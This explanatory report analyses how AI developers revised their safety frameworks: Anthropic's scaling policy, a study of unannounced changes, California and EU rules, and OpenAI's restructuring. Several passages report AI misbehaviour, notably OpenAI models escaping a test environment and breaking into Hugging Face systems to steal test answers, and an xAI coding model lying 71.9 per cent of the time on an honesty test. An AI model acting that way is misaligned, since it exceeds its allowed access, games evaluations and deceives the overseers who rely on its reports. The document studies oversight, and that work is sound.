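A footnote in version 2.0 contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This exception was more likely to apply than one for an extreme emergency, which might never happen, because competitors with weaker safeguards are normal in a commercial race.

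The changelog entry for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not the broader exception, so someone who read only the changelog would not have learned of it. The omission matters for the later dispute because many readers of the policy seem to have known about the promise but not the footnote.

Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged behind. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix obliges it to delay development in two situations:

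- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither condition holds. This situation is dangerous and likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, the first condition would seldom apply.

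In the appendix, Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily a delay.

### Security for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so each safety level came with a security standard.

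Version 2.2 narrowed that standard for the third level, ASL-3, by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that a biological attack was more likely to involve many outside users who had bypassed the model's safeguards. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in the same month, so it made the standard easier to meet at about the time it had to meet it. But it did so openly and gave a technical reason, and the timing alone does not establish a motive.

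Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections but changed what comes after them. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security for model weights on a scale up to SL5. Williams and Freund report that SL4, which is meant to stop theft by states, corresponds to the old policy's ASL-4 security standard. In Version 3.0, SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 illustrates how hard the higher levels are by quoting RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good argument against promising to reach SL5 alone, but weaker support for demoting SL4, the level version 3.0 recommends.

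### The research threshold and the affirmative case

The threshold for AI research is meant to identify when AI systems greatly accelerate the development of better AI systems. Version 2.1 split it in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

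On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and kept a single threshold resembling the old AI R&D-5. It also dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case, although the industry recommendations include a similar "strong argument".

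This sequence is the best evidence for reading the rewrite as erosion, because Anthropic removed a duty just as it was becoming less sure that the duty did not yet apply. However, Anthropic kept analysing the risk. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though its policy did not yet require one, and version 3.0 requires regular reports on the same subject. The important difference is that an affirmative case had to explain how the risks had become acceptable, whereas in a risk report Anthropic can find that they are high and explain why it is going ahead.

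Anthropic then changed the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.0 had set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By version 3.4, Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the normal rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounted for much of the doubling and further acceleration seemed likely.

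Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold advance. Fitting two such years into one would take an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace flat. Its reason was that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without ever crossing the threshold.

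### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. It describes the dangers, tests and safeguards, estimates the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund found no other leading developer that gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

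The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its own progress and to avoid lowering a goal merely because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

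Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that severe. The terms of a review are fairly strong, since reviewers see nearly everything, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their disagreements. But they cannot block a model, because the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision.

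That decision needs further approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger its competitors have already created. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must then both explicitly approve the report.

Later versions both strengthened and weakened these checks. In April, the trust gained its powers over outside reviews. In July, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Everyone else with that clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, so the July change left fewer people able to object.

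Version 3.0 probably made it easier for outsiders to learn what Anthropic's systems do, but it reduced their ability to get a model stopped. How much they learn still depends mostly on the company, which sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. It states in the policy that it will address legal requirements in such documents.

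Critics say this arrangement leaves the detailed promises in the voluntary document and puts little in the binding one. The first point is clearly correct, since Anthropic itself calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic published its reasons when it removed the promise to pause, but that promise was not part of the framework it had written to comply with the law.

The compliance framework is broader than version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which leaves out cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. The complaint is that the framework is not specific enough. A law that makes developers follow whatever they write gives them a reason to write in general terms, and that incentive would exist even if Anthropic had acted with the best intentions. A detailed voluntary promise may still be worth having, but the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.

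### The case for the rewrite and the case against

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. As Williams and Freund summarise his defence, he first argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, it would have had to install very costly safeguards or even pause. This gave the company a reason not to make the declaration, which could mislead the public about the risk.

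The other part of the defence is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company repeated this argument in June 2026, when it called for a pause that several leading developers would join and others could verify.

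Critics reply that Anthropic let its staff and the public believe the promise was binding. The opening sentence of version 2.2 supports this, since few people would read "a public commitment not to train or deploy" and expect a footnote to qualify it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and they understand why some people now trust its other commitments less.

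How much the loss of the promise matters depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have kept it. Williams and Freund doubted that it would, which is partly why they worry less than others about the loss. They think the company could have paused and fallen behind, used the footnote and argued that its own contribution to the danger was small, or dropped the promise openly, and they prefer the last option. Their initial reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive about the rewrite as a whole, and they stress that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

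Anthropic's own review of the old policy suggests that the promise had some force. The company says the policy led it to build better safeguards against biological misuse, because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. A promise can therefore work even if nobody expects the company to keep it whatever the consequences. This one worked for ASL-3, where compliance was manageable, and the dispute is about levels where it might not be.

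The argument about incentives is stronger, but the problem it describes has another possible remedy. If a company is reluctant to declare that it has crossed a threshold, someone else could make that judgement. Anthropic instead chose to reduce the consequences of crossing one. Williams and Freund suggest several promises that it could have made on its own with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain ability. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

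### The threshold statement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

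This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, before this was clear from its current models. This doesn't prove his argument, because AI was also advancing quickly, and the evaluator METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for several measures:

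- ambitious research projects on protecting model weights from the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies
- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside participants do
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

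Some of this work had begun months earlier, and the internal attack system was already complete. None of the measures is a pause. The practical effect is also unclear from the prospectus, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### The pauses announced on 30 November

Twenty days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

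*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the pause as lasting until the company had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, which leaves open whether the pause had already ended. Models that customers were already using stayed available. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one advanced model until it had done more testing.

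Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. It also adopted a rule against using a new frontier model for research into better models during the first 14 days. Amodei wants legislation to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The difference fits the company's general position that it would accept stricter rules for everyone than it will adopt alone.

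These steps count against one version of the erosion reading, the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its promise so that it would never have to stop. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and smaller research projects continuing meanwhile will recover only part of the lost time. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months. The six-week delay is in some tension with the argument that pausing alone achieves little, although Amodei distinguishes slowing down from stopping, which the essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

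They matter much less to whether oversight became weaker. Anthropic chose when the training delay would begin, how long it would last, and what progress would be enough to end it. If the company starts training in January, outsiders will have no published standard to cite in objecting. Under version 2.2, they could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down in November, so the delay does not show what the company would do if it wanted to continue, which is when a binding promise is most useful.

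Another step described in the essay does more for oversight. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require them at other developers too. The evaluators could judge whether the company is ready to resume training. But unless legislators act, Anthropic will still decide whether to take their advice, and it could lawfully end the arrangement, just as it lawfully ended its promise to pause.

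## How twelve developers revised their safety frameworks

When Anthropic added a broad competitor clause to its policy in 2024, the changelog did not mention it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published in September, was the first study to measure how common such omissions are. Lily Stelling and colleagues had scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but each score describes a framework on one date. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a public tracker called Watchtower, but it does not calculate how often changes go unannounced.

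### How Zhu counted silent revisions

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, along with each company's account of its changes. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each issued only one version, so the results cover seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. These seven had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of them line by line.

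Zhu traced 710 commitments and classified each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". A relocated commitment survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

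A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording an obligation at the same strength is not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. A change is announced if that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

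- strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its safety framework. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. Counting the partly announced changes as silent gives a strict rate of 58 ÷ 86, or 0.67, and excluding them gives a lenient rate of 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

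The end of the promise to pause is one of the 28 announced changes. Another change was only partly announced. Under the old rule, a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of how much a model has advanced, would trigger a full round of tests. Anthropic's account of its changes ran to more than 14,000 words and announced a new schedule for risk reports, but it did not mention that this trigger had been removed. Anthropic also dropped, without announcing it, a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

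### What the study found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient reading. A reader relying on the accounts would therefore have missed about three changes in ten entirely, and for another third would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

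Across the twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to just under half. The count also weights all changes equally, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as dropping a promise to pause.

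Companies were less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to acceleration "from historical rates". The change removed both the 2x figure and the dates, but the company's announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its 2025 framework offers outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

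On the lenient reading, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings shrinks to 33 against 30 per cent, which could easily be chance. Companies were about equally likely to mention either kind of change in some form, but more likely to be clear about it when they had tightened a rule. Zhu does not infer a motive, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about measures they have just introduced.

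Accounts of a revision that listed more separate items tended to omit less, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Only redlines, which are copies of the document with every edit marked, showed all the changes. Anthropic is the only company that publishes them, and it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it omitted two of the five on a strict reading.

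A few changes came without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also labelled 1.1, that covered a narrower range of models.

### How reliable the figures are

The most serious limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude models did the first pass, repeated it three times and re-coded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty. Zhu, who held the hypothesis, wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. The checks therefore show that models can apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but not that other people would read the documents the same way. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own revisions.

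The models agreed closely on whether and how a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On announcements, the two models that checked the sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

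Zhu's own rechecking lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The strict rate is therefore steadier, though it also depends on how finely one divides a document, and it falls to 49 per cent when counted by section instead of by commitment. There is no comparable study of another industry, so nobody can say whether AI companies are unusual.

### What the law requires of a revision

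Two sets of rules now apply to these revisions, but neither would have forced the companies to announce every change. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. Signatories must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

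A company could satisfy either rule by giving only a reason or a theme, such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive". Readers would then have to find the affected promises themselves. Zhu would also require companies to list every material change.

The strict rate of silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was 60 per cent for the three revisions before then and 67 per cent for the five since. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because there are so few revisions and the law may not cover some of the documents. For example, Anthropic's version 3.0 is one of the five, but Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate framework.

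The California law does more to stop developers from breaking their published frameworks than from changing them. It requires developers to follow the frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A developer that finds a rule inconvenient can avoid that risk by amending the rule before breaking it. Three companies instead left the text unchanged and argued that it did not apply.

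### Loosening a rule without editing it

#### A narrow reading

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model with High abilities needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical abilities needs them even during development. Before "large-scale internal deployment", a model with High cybersecurity ability also needs safeguards against misalignment, which means working against its developers' intentions.

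In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report, but argued that it did not need to produce one. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

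The framework's text gives OpenAI limited support. The phrase OpenAI cites, "in conjunction with", appears in the explanation of the risk, but the accompanying list of required safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere, however, OpenAI presents a misalignment report as its response to long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance", and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release, but it published its interpretation along with the model,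 so outsiders had no chance to object until the decision had been made.

#### An old evaluation

Google DeepMind promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

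Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project asked Google for the new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these supported the release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

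Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that Google tested the model with a focus on Deep Think mode and found that it reached none of the framework's critical levels. Google had therefore done substantial testing, but for about a week outsiders could see only the results for a weaker model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi called the delay unacceptable, along with the suggestion that Google had no duty to test. The same post quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who thought the critics were missing the point. Brown argued that anyone willing to use enough computing power on an existing model could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's, so the whole practice of testing at each release needs to change.

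#### An exempt product

In August 2025 xAI adopted an unusually clear rule that it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, more dangerous when the model acts on a computer than when it only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time and passed.

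Zhu's comparison of versions shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the threshold with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, and published no explanation.

The Midas Project brought all three cases to public attention and is a party to the arguments about them, so its interpretations need the same scrutiny as the companies'. But the xAI case is the easiest to judge because the rule set a numerical limit of 50, and the result was 71.9. The only point left to dispute was which models the rule covered.

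### Competitor clauses compared

Three of the leading developers now let their rivals' conduct affect their own safeguards.

| Company | When rivals' conduct matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It is clearly ahead, or every close rival can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic must delay if its own safeguards fall short; otherwise it has no duty to |
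| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Google is deciding whether to deploy a model | It may consider how much the model adds to the risk from rivals' models |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited. The company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet after a careless release, because one more dangerous model adds less to a danger that already exists. OpenAI would make all these judgements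 itself, though it promises to share information in support of the comparison.

Under these clauses, one developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards could also give several others grounds to relax theirs at the same time, and each would be following its own policy.

OpenAI did list its clause in the changelog, but its announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now release High-risk models with suitable safeguards. Zhu found 32 material changes to existing commitments in this revision, 30 of which loosened them. OpenAI may still be right that the safeguards it now describes are better, since a count of loosened commitments does not measure how well the safeguards work.

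Meta made a similar change without reference to rivals. Its framework used to prescribe "Do not release" for high-risk models. It now prescribes "Deploy with mitigations", provided Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards will withstand attack. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers these retreats in a wider assessment of nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

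| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework. The experts graded each whole framework as it now stands, so one that has got worse can still score higher than its rivals.

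The grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed. The panel includes the president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February. The institute also added two indicators this year, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower overall grade does not necessarily mean that a company's conduct got worse.

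The military indicator also reflects lawful policy changes. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties.

Permitting a new use does not in itself weaken oversight, and Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, giving up a Pentagon contract over them. The bigger concern is that people outside the armed forces can learn little about such uses. Reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

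### Revisions that tightened the rules

Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, it strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. Meta's revision the same month strengthened thirteen, weakened eleven and added 57, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. Zhu found the largest gap in candour between weakenings and strengthenings in Google's revision. On the strict reading, all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings.

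OpenAI provides stronger evidence that a framework can change what its developer does. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) thought this looked like Critical ability. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

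Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a different unreleased model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety and that it described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

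The pause was costly, and OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in computing, estimating that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. But the pause fell short of the complete halt set out in the framework, because some work on Astra continued under the strictest security controls while much of the rest was on hold.

Whether OpenAI had to halt all development depends on whether a model counts as Critical when the company "cannot rule out" that it is. Fortune reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI wrote only that the model "may meet" the threshold. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. Treating Astra the same way would have meant stopping all development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level.

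In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced the pause sixteen months later, it was still working on the rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore deciding what the Critical level should require when it already had a model that might have reached that level.

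## OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI's managers write and interpret its safety framework, but its directors can overrule them. Control over the directors therefore matters more than any one version of the framework, and OpenAI has rearranged that control several times. It began in 2015 as a charity with no owners, and since October 2025 it has been a charity that controls a business owned mostly by investors and employees. No court has found any of the steps in between unlawful.

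### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. State attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, are the outsiders with the clearest power to take the directors to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI, which operates and holds assets in California.

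In March 2019 OpenAI's directors created a limited partnership that could accept investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board had full control of the partnership. The board could have refused to create it, and the attorney general of California or Delaware could have challenged it. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, and OpenAI would continue to need Microsoft's money.

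The board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody had the legal authority to overrule them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was reinstated and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair of the new board. The nonprofit kept the same legal powers, but any later board would know that using them might lead most employees to leave. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) traces OpenAI's effort to restructure back to this episode.

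On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health and education. The board could still have dropped its plan, but the only outsiders well placed to stop it were the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking both attorneys general to block the plan. California charities and labour groups separately petitioned their state's attorney general. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, gives the attorneys general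 more credit than OpenAI did. According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *OpenAI*, they rejected the plan and forced a new structure.

OpenAI completed the revised conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion. The conversion also removed the cap on investors' returns.

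The conversion weakened the foundation's oversight compared with the 2019 structure, though the foundation kept much more power than it would have under the December 2024 plan. Its board used to run the whole enterprise for the sake of the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. On most subjects, the new company's directors may weigh that mission against shareholders' interests, and Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, points out that the board decides how to weigh them and what to report. This sequence fits Grillo and Prato's model of lowered expectations, since the drastic first proposal made a partial loss of oversight look like a gain. OpenAI may not have planned it that way. The simpler explanation is that it wanted the first plan but could not get the attorneys general to accept it.

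### The conditions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, let the conversion proceed in return for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains the fuller list, and Delaware's largely matches it. The table covers the commitments most relevant to oversight of the company's AI systems.

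| Commitment | Effect | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The foundation's board may choose to give up the shares |
| Mission-only rule | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances | Someone has to decide which questions count as safety or security |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the foundation can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the safety framework would allow it | The foundation's board can change the committee's authority after notifying the state |
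| Separate directors | The committee's chair and at least one other foundation director stay off the company's board | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
| Independent majority | Most of the company's directors must be independent of it | The company's board judges its own members' independence |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning of a change in control, mission or the foundation's share rights | The state receives a warning, not a veto |

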